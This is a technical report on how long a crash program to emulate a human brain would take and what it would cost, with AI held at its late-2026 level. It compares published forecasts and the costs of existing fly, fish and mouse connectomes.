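# How Long a Crash Program for Human Brain Emulation Would Take, and What It Would Cost, with AI Frozen at Today's Level

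## What the program would have to deliver

A whole brain emulation would be a computer model that behaves like a brain because it reproduces what happens inside one, down to individual neurons and the connections between them. Neuroscientists have built rough models that include every neuron of a worm, a zebrafish larva or a fruit fly, but Schons finds in *Building Brains on a Computer* that none has all the parts an emulation needs. Work on mouse and human brains is much less advanced.

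Some people who want governments to halt development of the most capable AI systems would use the time to emulate human brains. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for such a halt. According to its strategy update, MIRI (2024), Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky want humanity to enhance human intelligence first, for instance by "uploading" people, and then leave the problem of making AI safe to the resulting smarter minds.

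### Emulation and simulation

The roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is the source of the usual definitions. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal chain of causes that leads to them.

They give a formal version. Suppose a system has a state x that changes from one moment to the next under some rule f, given inputs I, and produces outputs O:

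x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X and rule F, simulates the first if the same inputs produce the same outputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabeling of states. No model of a brain could strictly meet this standard. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences grow until the model and the brain behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the model does is something the brain might have done.

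*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps this distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. Such a model can imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the writer's brain. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

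A model's size alone does not determine whether it is a simulation or an emulation. Schons recounts that in 2024 researchers at Fudan University ran a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, but they had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of its real number of connections. Zanichelli and colleagues require a "whole brain" model to include at least 90 percent of the neurons. The Fudan model meets that requirement, but it is still a simulation. A Berkeley group's fruit fly model from the same year has only about 140,000 neurons, but it uses their real wiring and its response to the taste of sugar convincingly matches that of real flies. Most of the virtual brain is silent, however, and the model does not learn.

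Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail at which a brain could be emulated, from abstract information-processing modules to quantum interactions. Participants in an informal poll at their workshop mostly favored levels from networks of spiking neurons down to models that also track ion channels and the concentrations of signaling chemicals. Emulation is feasible only if there is a level below which fine detail stops mattering to behavior and a simpler rule can stand in for it, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. If there is such a level, the builders need a full list of parts and the local rules by which those parts affect each other, but not a theory of how thought arises from them. That is the main attraction of the approach, though they concede that some understanding of the higher levels is necessary, if only to know what to test.

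The roadmap's stated aim was only to identify the technologies that emulation would require, the main uncertainties, and the experiments that could reduce them, so that critics would have something specific to criticize. Its milestones begin with small circuits such as the retina, followed by a worm, an insect, a mouse, a larger mammal and finally a human.

### Neurons, synapses and voxels

A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals through branching fibers. When the combined input is strong enough, it typically fires a brief electrical pulse along an outgoing fiber called the axon. A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes a signal to another, and its strength determines how much the first neuron's firing affects the second. A connectome is a complete map of a brain's neurons and the synapses between them.

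The table gives round figures, mostly from Zanichelli and colleagues. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Species | Neurons | Brain volume | Neurons per cubic millimeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ | 3.5 million |
| Mouse | 70 million | 500 mm³ | 140,000 |
| Human | 86 billion | 1,200 cm³ (1.2 million mm³) | 72,000 |

Imaging plans tend to use 500 cubic millimeters for the volume of a mouse brain, though measured brains are a little smaller, at 420 to 460. Human brains range from about 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimeters.

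A human brain has about 1,230 times as many neurons as a mouse brain (86 billion ÷ 70 million) but 2,400 times the volume (1.2 million mm³ ÷ 500 mm³), because human neurons sit further apart. Imaging costs scale with volume, since microscopes have to cover all of it, while costs quoted per neuron scale with neuron count. Two estimates scaled up from the mouse can therefore differ by a factor of about two even if they assume the same technology.

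Synapse counts are much less certain. Zanichelli and colleagues give 164 trillion, plus or minus 17 percent, for the human neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. They cite 100 to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain.

The program also can't save much by leaving out parts of the brain. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, holds 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons in about a tenth of its volume. Omitting it would break the 90 percent rule by a wide margin and save only about a tenth of the imaging.

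A voxel is a three-dimensional pixel, and its size limits the finest detail that an image can show. The thinnest axons are around 50 nanometers across or less (a nanometer is a millionth of a millimeter), so voxels have to be several times smaller than that. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, gives about 15 nanometers on a side as typical. At that size, 1,200 cubic centimeters contains 3.6 × 10²⁰ voxels. At 10 nanometers it contains 1.2 × 10²¹, more than three times as many, because the count rises with the cube of the resolution. Small differences in the assumed resolution therefore lead to large differences in the estimated cost.

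### From living tissue to a running model

The work begins with recording neurons as they fire in living tissue, using fine electrodes or microscopes that pick up light from fluorescent proteins. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, these recordings help set the model's parameters and are later used to check the model. The most anyone has recorded at once is roughly 80 percent of an animal's neurons, in zebrafish larvae. In people, researchers have recorded about a hundred neurons at a time from a single probe during surgery.

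The next step is to map the brain. The brain must be dead, and both of the main imaging methods destroy it. Technicians first fix the tissue chemically to preserve its structure. For electron microscopy, they cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick and image each slice with a beam of electrons, which shows synapses clearly but almost none of the chemistry. The main alternative, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel until ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses, and it can also show labeled molecules.

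Tracing turns the images into a connectome. Software assigns each voxel to a neuron, a step called segmentation. People or other programs then find and correct the places where it has split one neuron in two or merged two into one, a step called proofreading.

The fourth step adds behavior to the map. Each digital neuron is a set of equations with adjustable parameters, such as how quickly the cell recovers after firing or how strongly a given synapse acts. Modelers tune these until the digital cells respond as recorded cells do. For a whole human brain, they will have almost no recordings to tune against, so they would have to infer how each neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules. They would first have to learn to make this inference, called structure-to-function prediction, in small animals, where they can both record and map the same neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues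 call such prediction an unsolved challenge.

Finally, the model has to run, and it needs a real or virtual body to supply sight and hearing and carry out its movements. The builders can use mismatches between its behavior and the original's to find what they left out.

Much of this work can proceed in parallel. Sandberg and Bostrom found few cases in which one technology must be finished before work on another can start. The human scan is the exception. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on emulation as a safety strategy, points out that if the team images a human brain and later discovers that it needed a molecular marker nobody stained for, it can't go back and rescan that brain. The memo concludes that the team would almost certainly want to take at least one mouse, and plausibly many, through the full sequence first.

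### Three possible finish lines

"A human brain emulation" could mean any of three products, and an estimate of years or dollars means little until it says which.

The least demanding version is a generic human brain with fixed synapses, meaning that the strengths of its connections never change. It would run on real human wiring and produce recognizably human activity. This corresponds roughly to what Sandberg and Bostrom call a functional brain emulation, which must show a substantial range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep or wakefulness. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* compares it to an artificial neural network with frozen weights, and predicts plausible behavior for seconds or minutes but no new lasting memories. According to the memo, most published feasibility analyses assume this version, often implicitly.

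A generic brain that learns is a harder target. Sandberg and Bostrom's criterion is the full range of human behavior and learning capacity. Meeting it requires everything the fixed brain requires, plus the rules of plasticity, the changes in synapses and neurons that underlie learning and memory. An image of a dead brain shows the synapses at only one instant, so the program would have to find those rules some other way.

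The third product is an emulation of a particular person. It must resemble the original brain more than it resembles any other, and must keep most of that person's memories and skills. Researchers could test this fairly cleanly in animals by training one, scanning it, and seeing whether the emulation still performs the trick. Schons considers it entirely unclear how accurate the copy of a human would have to be. At the 2007 workshop, one participant thought that a network of spiking neurons was the minimum needed to capture an individual, while others wanted to include ion channels and membrane voltages as well.

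Even the generic versions would probably start from a single donor. One person's neurons do not match one-to-one with another's, so there is no average human connectome to scan. The basic imaging job is therefore much the same for all three versions. They differ in how much error they can tolerate, how much biology modelers must work out beforehand, and how long the result takes to check. Imaging costs would differ only if the more ambitious versions turned out to need more kinds of molecules labeled, which would mean more passes through the microscope.

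A fixed brain is not enough for the plan that Soares and Yudkowsky favor, because research takes months or years and a mind that cannot retain what it found out this morning cannot do it. A generic brain that learns might be enough, after an education of unknown length. The natural choice is to emulate a particular person who is already good at the work. Sandberg and Bostrom have a separate criterion for an emulation that can do a human job, but they set it aside, along with consciousness and personal identity, as too poorly understood to plan for. They did not think it obvious that meeting their other criteria would guarantee that an emulation could do such a job.

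### The crash program, the AI freeze and the cost formula

In this report, a crash program is a centrally run, urgently funded project whose pace depends on what is physically and scientifically possible, not on its budget. Sandberg and Bostrom expected extra funding to scale up scanning and computing fairly easily, but to do much less for gaps in neuroscience. Staff would also be scarce. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including neighboring fields. In 2023, Sandberg chaired a workshop held by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit, on which approaches a coordinated effort could speed up.

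This report assumes an AI freeze, in which AI systems stay at their December 2026 level for the whole program. The freeze is a simplified version of the "halt" that MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes, a moratorium on frontier AI development. Under the freeze, the program can run as many copies of existing systems as it can pay for, and microscopes, chemistry and ordinary engineering can still improve. A real moratorium might also permit better narrow tools, such as tracing software, which would change the schedule.

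The cost of the program, or of any part of it, is

total cost = development + equipment + (running cost per year × years of operation)

Development covers research, prototypes and the animal work that has to succeed first. Equipment is microscopes, buildings and computers. Running costs are wages, power, supplies and repairs.

Imaging work can be measured in microscope-years, the work of one instrument running for a year. If the job takes W microscope-years, N instruments finish it in W/N years. If each instrument costs p to buy and r per year to run, the equipment costs pN and running it costs rN × W/N = rW, which doesn't depend on N. Finishing in half the time therefore doubles the equipment cost but doesn't change the total running cost.

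A hypothetical job of 1,000 microscope-years would take 200 instruments five years, or 1,000 instruments one year at five times the equipment cost. Taking longer than five years would save little, because the program would have to replace instruments as they wore out. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts their useful life at three to five years.

Development cannot be divided up this way. Doubling the number of laboratories does not halve the time it takes to find out whether a mouse emulation behaves like a mouse, and those years must be added to the years of operation in the formula.

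## Published estimates of the years and the money

Published cost estimates for a human brain emulation range from about $5 billion to about $500 billion, and estimated dates range from 2028 to 2125. None of the estimates assumes both a crash program and an AI freeze. Several cover only part of the work, so comparing them requires knowing what each one covers.

### Schons and co-workers

Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, has estimated both dates and costs. In an October 2025 guide, Schons put a mouse emulation in the mid-2030s and a human one in the late 2040s, assuming generous funding for the intermediate steps and no major setbacks. A more conservative estimate adds 10 to 20 years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human, which moves the human emulation to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

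The estimated time from mouse to human emulation depends largely on how fast costs fall. Schons starts from a roughly 1,000-fold difference in scale. If costs fall at about the pace of Moore's law, the long-running trend for computing to get cheaper, closing that gap takes roughly 20 years. If they fall as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing did, it might take less than ten. The two optimistic dates are about 13 years apart, which is between those figures. A crash program could in principle skip some of those years if a government were willing to pay today's price.

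It could not skip the experiments that have to come first. Schons lists three preconditions for starting work on a human brain:

- a faithful emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, in 3 to 8 years for about $100 million
- tracing of neurons with no human labor, in 3 to 5 years for $5 million to $50 million
- a test of whether structure-to-function prediction works, in 2 to 10 years for $50 million to $100 million

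Together these cost $155 million to $250 million, far less than any estimate for the human brain. More money would probably not shorten them much, because the uncertainty is about whether the methods work.

In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons estimates that the first convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion and, if that works, the first human one would cost tens of billions. The costs could easily be ten times higher. The result would be a generic brain, because the builders would almost certainly have to combine data from many individuals.

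The same essay estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion and later ones tens of billions each. A complete emulation therefore seems to cost less than the map it depends on. The most likely explanation is that the essay prices the map at today's costs for microscopes and storage, whereas the emulation would be built in the 2040s, after costs had fallen. A crash program starting now would have to pay the $100 billion for its map. It might pay more, because Schons gets that figure by multiplying the cost of a mouse map by 1,000, and a human brain has 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain.

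A three-page summary of the same research, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), marks budgets of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one on a chart of cost per neuron. These are thresholds for what a very large project might afford, not forecasts of what the maps will cost. They work out to about $14 per neuron for the mouse and $1.16 for the human. The chart projects a cost of around $1 per neuron by 2030, which would put a human map at $86 billion. Elsewhere the summary lists human emulation as a project for $10 billion or more, which a coalition of governments, philanthropists and companies would take on "in about a decade or more".

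Isaak Freeman, a co-author of the 2025 report, expects human brain emulation to take 10 to 25 years and cost $5 billion to $50 billion, according to *Can We Outsmart AI by Uploading Our Minds?*, a summary of Freeman's roadmap on the AI news site Machine Heart. The plan calls for hundreds of next-generation microscopes running for years, labels for more than 30 receptors and signaling molecules, and X-ray microscopes that could image a whole human brain within a year. Freeman would test the emulation by giving it a virtual body and seeing whether it can forage and learn.

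In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research nonprofit in Seattle, described human brain emulation as "likely a few decades away". The institute says it would take something like an entire data center and an unprecedented financial commitment, but gives no cost figure. It also repeats Schons's estimate of three to eight years for a fly or a larval zebrafish. One of the institute's investigators, Anton Arkhipov, is another co-author of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, so the agreement between Schons, Freeman and the Allen Institute is weaker evidence than three independent estimates.

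### Dalrymple's plan

David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, presented a much more expensive plan at the 2023 workshop that Sandberg chaired. Dalrymple described it as the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. He discussed it later that year with Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of MIRI and a host in an online dialogue, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* The price they discussed was about $500 billion over 15 years, which would mean finishing around 2038.

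In the dialogue, Dalrymple works out the cost of the microscopes, the largest known item in the budget, at $120 billion before any research or operating costs. He also considers a luckier case, in which a neuron's shape and the size of its synapses are enough to predict which receptors it has. X-ray imaging would then suffice, and the equipment would cost about $3 billion, one-fortieth as much. Biologists do not yet know whether receptors can be predicted this way.

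The 2040 date depends on a lot going right. Dalrymple was about 70 percent confident that membrane proteins, which include receptors and ion channels, would be a blocker, and about 30 percent confident that glia, the brain's non-neuronal support cells, would be one. The host also recalled him saying that the upload might resemble H.M., a patient who could not form new memories, because plasticity would still be unsolved and the upload's synapses would be fixed.

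Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome was far more optimistic at the same event. According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), he discussed uploading a human brain within five years and thought that scanning every synapse could take a year and cost less than $100 million, about a thousandth of what others expect. In the dialogue, however, Dalrymple names McIntyre as one of the people behind his own estimate of roughly $100 billion, so "million" in the workshop summary may be a slip for "billion". The five-year timeline looks unrealistic in any case, because it would end in 2028 and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* notes that there was still no mouse connectome in 2026.

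### The 2026 memo

That memo largely accepts Schons's dates. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a human emulation is decades away unless someone first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The earliest expert estimates are in the mid-2040s.

The memo's best-known conclusion is that emulation is unlikely to arrive before AGI, because the author expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. An AI freeze would remove that deadline. The memo's dates for emulation also assume current funding, and the author concedes that spending hundreds of billions of dollars, as companies now do on AI, would shift them meaningfully.

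The memo also estimates that emulation would take about a year or more if AGI arrived tomorrow. Learning the rules by which neurons behave would take 3 to 12 months, checking a mouse 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human 2 to 4 months. In sequence, these steps would take 7 to 20 months. This scenario is the opposite of the frozen-AI case, but it gives a rough idea of how long the physical work takes once somebody knows exactly what to do and can pay for it. If the estimate is roughly right, most of the decades in the other estimates are spent working out the methods and waiting for money.

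### Sandberg's Monte Carlo model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to put probabilities on the date. A Monte Carlo model repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs and looks at the spread of results. In each of Sandberg's runs, emulation arrives once the slowest of three requirements is ready:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

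To find the hardware date, the model first draws a level of detail, centered on detailed electrophysiology, and converts it into a required computing speed C. It then draws a budget B for computing, between $1 million and $1 billion, with a $3 million budget as likely as a $300 million one on a logarithmic scale. Finally, it fits an S-shaped curve M(t) to a random resample of historical data on computing speed per dollar. The hardware is ready in the year when the budget buys enough speed:

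M(t) × B = C

For the other two dates, serious research begins at a random point in the following 30 years. Scanning then takes about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten. The time needed for the neuroscience, meaning the ability to turn the scan into a working model, has a standard deviation of 30 years. Sandberg considered this the hardest part to estimate, because nobody will know which past projects it resembles until they understand the problem much better.

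Across 100,000 runs, the median date of success was 2064, and half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. The chance of success before 2040 was 2.4 percent. The median excludes the 20 percent of runs in which computers never became good enough, so only about 40 percent of all runs had succeeded by 2064 (0.8 × 0.5).

The result is very sensitive to the curve fitted to the computing data. With an older data set, the median moved to 2059, but in 51 percent of runs the hardware never became available. With a plain exponential, the median moved to 2115, because that curve follows the slower long-run trend and mostly does not capture the speedup after 2000.

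Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56 percent of the model's runs, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. Opinion in the field has since shifted, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025* names experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of both hardware and algorithms. A crash program would start at once and could spend far more than $1 billion on computers, so it would not have to wait to begin or wait for hardware to become affordable. That leaves about a decade for scanning and a very uncertain time for neuroscience. The model has no budget for scanning, and Sandberg warned that its inputs were mostly his own guesses.

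### What other neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists in 2024, some experts on memory and the rest from a computational neuroscience conference. The median estimates were around 2045 for an emulation of a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human.

The human date is more than 70 years later than Schons's optimistic one. Part of the difference probably comes from the question, which specified neither funding nor the pace of AI progress, so many participants may have imagined research continuing much as it does now. Another part comes from doubt that emulation is possible. The median participant gave only about a 40 percent chance that a successful emulation could even in theory be made from the structure of a preserved brain. People who work on emulation are presumably more hopeful. Only 7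 percent of the conference group and 12 percent of the memory experts replied, and it is hard to tell which way that skews the answers.

A 2005 survey of 26 technology experts, described in AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey*, got a median estimate of 2085 for machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain". That description could include an AI that works nothing like a brain.

### The estimates compared

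| Estimate | Finish line | Date or duration | Cost | Funding assumed | AI progress assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schons, 2025 and 2026 | Generic human brain | Late 2040s; late 2060s to late 2090s if conservative | Tens of billions, possibly 10 times more | Generous for the intermediate steps | Better tracing and hardware, limited help elsewhere |
| *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, 2025 | Human connectome only | None | $100 billion threshold | Very large project | Cost per neuron keeps falling |
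| Freeman, in Machine Heart, undated | Human brain that behaves and learns in a virtual body | 10 to 25 years | $5 billion to $50 billion | On the scale of the Human Genome Project or Apollo | AI does the tracing |
| Allen Institute, 2026 | Human emulation | A few decades | No figure | "Unprecedented" | Not stated |
| Dalrymple, in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, 2023 | Human upload, possibly with no new memories | 15 years; before 2040 | About $500 billion | Unlimited | AI helps with tracing and modeling |
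| McIntyre, in Foresight Institute, 2023 | Human upload | 5 years | Under $100 million for the scan | Not stated | AI learns to interpret brain structure |
| *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, 2026 | Human emulation, mostly with fixed synapses | Mid-2040s at the earliest | $4 billion to $100 billion for the scan | Current levels | No AGI |
| The same memo, with AGI | Human emulation | About a year or more after AGI | Same scan | Enough to run the scan in parallel | AGI or better |
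| Sandberg, 2014 | Human emulation in real time | Median 2064 | $1 million to $1 billion for computing only | Research starts within 30 years | None specified; computing gets cheaper |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025 | Human emulation | Median 2125 | None | Not specified | Not specified |

### Why the totals differ a hundredfold

Freeman's lowest total is $5 billion and Dalrymple's is $500 billion. Part of the gap comes from the imaging equipment, since Freeman's estimate calls for hundreds of microscopes and Dalrymple's for about 600,000. The memo's price for a scan also depends on the equipment. It is $100 billion with electron microscopy and $4 billion with an optimized form of expansion microscopy. Low estimates tend to rely on machines that still have to be developed. The $4 billion method, for example, combines the speed of one existing system with the fine detail of another,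 which nobody has done yet.

Three of the figures are close to $100 billion, but they cover different things. Schons's estimate scales up the full cost of mapping a mouse brain. The memo's estimate covers electron microscopes, and Dalrymple's covers light microscopes, with no staff, research or computers. Each would need different additions to cover a complete program.

All the totals also assume that tracing becomes much cheaper. Proofreading a mouse neuron has recently cost about $1,000, according to Schons. At that price, proofreading the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $86 trillion, more than 170 times Dalrymple's total. Every estimate in the billions therefore depends on software doing nearly all of the proofreading.

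Plasticity is mostly missing from these estimates. Schons's definition of a faithful emulation requires the growth and pruning of connections, but his $100 million budget for an insect gives no figure for them, only a question mark and the note "highly uncertain - no guess". The budget covers recordings and maps from 50 animals, a virtual body and a 20 percent buffer. It also omits part of the cost of neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how neurons respond. These omissions support the memo's view that Schons's dates are for a brain with fixed synapses.

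The memo puts the cost of learning the rules of plasticity at about $100 million if a million measurements are enough, and at $5 billion to $10 billion if 100 million measurements are needed. It leaves open which number is closer. The higher cost would add at most 2 percent to Dalrymple's total but would double or triple Freeman's lowest total.

### How much they rely on better AI

McIntyre's estimate relies on AI the most, because he expected transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to learn the "structural language" of the brain. Dalrymple's talk, *Rethinking Uploading Given 10-year AI Timelines*, discussed using AI to fill in missing parameters. Freeman's estimate needs AI to trace neurons more accurately. All three estimates would have to be adjusted for a program with AI frozen at today's level.

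Schons's dates depend less on AI progress. He expects machine learning to take over proofreading, and AI and general computing trends to produce better computers without any help from the program. But he doubts that AI will speed up the whole process, because chemistry and physics set the time it takes to handle tissue, and people need years of practice to do it well. Sandberg's model includes no AI progress as such, only cheaper computing, which an AI freeze would not necessarily stop. The memo's "no AGI" case is the closest to a freeze, though it still allows AI progress short of AGI.

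The freeze also begins in December 2026, after all of these estimates were made. Some of the AI progress they assumed has already happened, and the program could still use it. Losing the rest would make the dates later, while crash funding would make most of them earlier. None of the estimates gives the size of either adjustment.

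## What the fly and mouse brain maps have cost

Published whole-brain connectomes cover about ten worms, a fruit fly larva and two adult fruit flies. The largest volume of mouse brain anyone has reconstructed in this detail is one cubic millimeter, a five-hundredth of the whole. Every cost estimate for a complete mouse or human map is extrapolated from a few projects.

| Map | Published | Neurons | Time taken | Proofreading | Cost per neuron | Total cost |
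|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 1986 | 302 | Over 10 years | All work by hand | $16,500 | $5 million (calculated) |
| Female fruit fly | 2024 | 139,255 | Over 10 years | 33 person-years | $214 | $30 million (calculated) |
| Male fruit fly | 2025–26 | 166,700 | 10 years | 44 person-years | No figure | No figure |
| Zebrafish larva | Unfinished in 2025 | About 100,000 | Since 2019 | Under way in 2025 | $100 | Over $10 million |
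| Mouse cortex, 1 mm³ | 2025 | 120,000 | About 9 years | About 1,700 axons | $830 (calculated) | $100 million |

The published costs per neuron are estimates by Zanichelli and colleagues and by Schons. They are adjusted for inflation and cover every step from preparing the tissue to correcting errors in the traced neurons.

### Worms, flies and fish

Researchers took more than ten years to map the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in the 1970s and 1980s because they had to do it by hand, according to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*. The map cost about $5 million, or $16,500 per neuron.

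The first map of an adult fruit fly's brain, FlyWire, also took more than a decade. Davi Bock's laboratory, then at the Janelia Research Campus, produced the 21 million electron microscope images behind it, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). A consortium of about 300 people contributed to the finished map of 139,255 neurons. *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*, from the UK's public research funder, UKRI, describes it as the first map of an entire brain for an animal that can walk and see.

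FlyWire cost about $30 million, or $214 per neuron. Proofreading took 33 person-years (one person-year is a year of one person's work). At the $150,000 per person-year that Schons budgets for a mouse project, that would have cost about $5 million, a sixth of the total. Proofreading also doesn't explain why the project took a decade, because 33 person-years over that time is only three or four people working full time. Much of the decade presumably went into imaging and into developing software that could trace neurons well enough to be worth correcting, which a crash program would already have.

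The second adult map covers a male fly's whole central nervous system, which Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* lists as the central brain, the optic lobes and the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The researchers released the map in late 2025, and the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology announced its publication in September 2026 in *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). The map contains 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labor. The project lasted ten years and found 125 million connections, according to Darth Sahara's *10 лет, 166 000 нейронов и 125 млн связей* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT.

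At 2,000 working hours a year, mapping the female fly took 28 minutes of labor per neuron (33 person-years × 2,000 hours ÷ 139,255 neurons), and mapping the male took 32 minutes (44 × 2,000 ÷ 166,700). The two totals may not count the same tasks, but by these figures labor per neuron did not fall between the first fly and the second.

The zebrafish price is less certain because Schons quoted it before the map was finished. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish while it performed tasks, then imaged the same animal's brain with an electron microscope. This took hundreds of attempts. According to Schons, the project had cost more than $10 million since 2019, proofreading was the most laborious part, and the full connectome was due in 2026. The remaining proofreading would push the price above $100 per neuron, but some of the $10 million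 paid for the recordings rather than the map.

### A cubic millimeter of mouse

MICrONS, a consortium set up in 2016 under the US intelligence research agency IARPA, produced the largest detailed map of mouse tissue. It started with a block of visual cortex measuring 250 by 140 by 90 micrometers, about 0.3 percent of a cubic millimeter, then scaled up to a cubic millimeter. The team also recorded activity from about 75,000 neurons before the animal died. The project cost about $100 million, most of it spent on the connectome. Schons counts about 100 names on the consortium's list.

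The volume contains about 120,000 neurons, and software has found 523 million synapses in it. But by January 2025 people had corrected the axons of only about 1,700 neurons, or 1.4 percent, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The table's figure of $830 per neuron is therefore the price of a mostly uncorrected map.

Correcting the rest by hand would be very expensive because mouse neurons are much larger and more branched than fly neurons. A fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to proofread, while a complex mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. Human neurons are no easier to proofread. Shapson-Coe and colleagues mapped about a cubic millimeter of human cortex removed during epilepsy surgery. Their software identified about 16,000 cells, but the original release included only 104 corrected cells. Expert reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected.

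### The 2023 estimate for a whole mouse brain

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published a study of what it would take to map a whole mouse brain. Imaging would occupy 20 electron microscopes for about five years and produce about 500 petabytes of data. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit developing a rival method, adapted the study's cost estimates for each stage:

| Stage | Duration | Cost |
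|---|---|---|
| Imaging | 5 years | $200 million to $300 million |
| Aligning the images and segmentation | 2 years | $800 million |
| Proofreading | 7 to 15 years | $7 billion to $21 billion |
| Total (calculated) | Up to 17 years | $8 billion to $22 billion |

The durations add up to as much as 22 years, so a total of 17 implies that some stages would overlap. The proofreading figures are rough. E11 Bio also gives a rate of $2 billion a year, which would come to $14 billion to $30 billion over 7 to 15 years. Asimov Press rounds the whole estimate to about 15 years and $10 billion.

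Proofreading makes up 86 to 95 percent of the total in the table. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* says that proofreading a whole mouse connectome might take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time, some 3,000 times as much as FlyWire needed. It still recommended a whole mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years, provided that researchers found a way to automate most of the proofreading.

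Even $21 billion may have been too low for proofreading by hand. For 70 million neurons, 100,000 person-years is 2.9 hours each, and $7 billion to $21 billion is $100 to $300 each. Proofreading a mouse neuron has recently cost about $1,000, which would bring the total to $70 billion. The difference may be because people have so far concentrated on large, complex neurons, in which case the average neuron in a whole brain would cost less to proofread.

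### How the estimate fell below $300 million

By October 2025, Schons was estimating $200 million to $300 million for the first mouse connectome and $50 million to $75 million for each one after that. A few months later he wrote that recent advances had opened a path to mapping a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million.

Almost all of the drop comes from assuming that proofreading is "basically automated". Schons says a price in the low hundreds of millions for a first map depends on this.

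Wellcome already estimated imaging alone at $200 million to $300 million, so about 90 percent or more of the fall in estimated cost comes from removing $7 billion to $21 billion of proofreading.

Faster segmentation accounts for most of the rest. Schons reports that segmenting a mouse brain in 2022 would have taken 1,000 graphics processors (GPUs) 226 years. Better algorithms and chips had cut that to one or two years by 2025.

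The case for automated proofreading rests largely on PATHFINDER, a neuron-tracing program that Google Research released in May 2025. People using it can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometers of tissue per hour. Schons takes Wellcome's figure of 100,000 person-years to imply a speed of 800 cubic micrometers per hour, so proofreading with PATHFINDER would be 84 times as fast. On that basis, proofreading a mouse brain would cost $83 million to $250 million.

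The improvement looks smaller with an ordinary working year. A mouse brain contains 500 billion cubic micrometers, and 100,000 people working 2,000 hours each would have to cover 2,500 of them per hour, not 800. PATHFINDER would then be 27 times as fast:

500 billion µm³ ÷ 67,200 µm³ per hour = 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years

At Wellcome's implied wages of $70,000 to $210,000 a year, proofreading alone would cost $260 million to $780 million, about as much as Schons's whole budget for a first map, or more. His lower estimates require software several times better still, or a method that avoids most of the tracing.

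Barcoding, which gives each neuron its own combination of marker proteins, might be such a method. Some of the people behind E11 Bio's version have suggested that it could produce several mouse connectomes in three years for $150 million. Schons's budget puts the cost at about $200 million for one and $300 million to $500 million for several, though more optimistic assumptions could halve these figures.

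The budget is also based on a five-year project with $50 million of microscopes and 1,000 GPUs. Infrastructure costs $150 million to $250 million, and each brain adds $30 million to $90 million, so the first map costs much more than later ones.

### Where the mouse projects stand in late 2026

Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain. In September 2026 the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology described the male fly map as the largest whole-brain connectome to date, and a mouse has 420 times as many neurons as that fly.

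The main American effort is BRAIN CONNECTS, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched in 2023 with $150 million for 11 projects over five years. It aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete connectome by 2033. E11 Bio's supporters think their mouse maps would cost about as much as this whole program.

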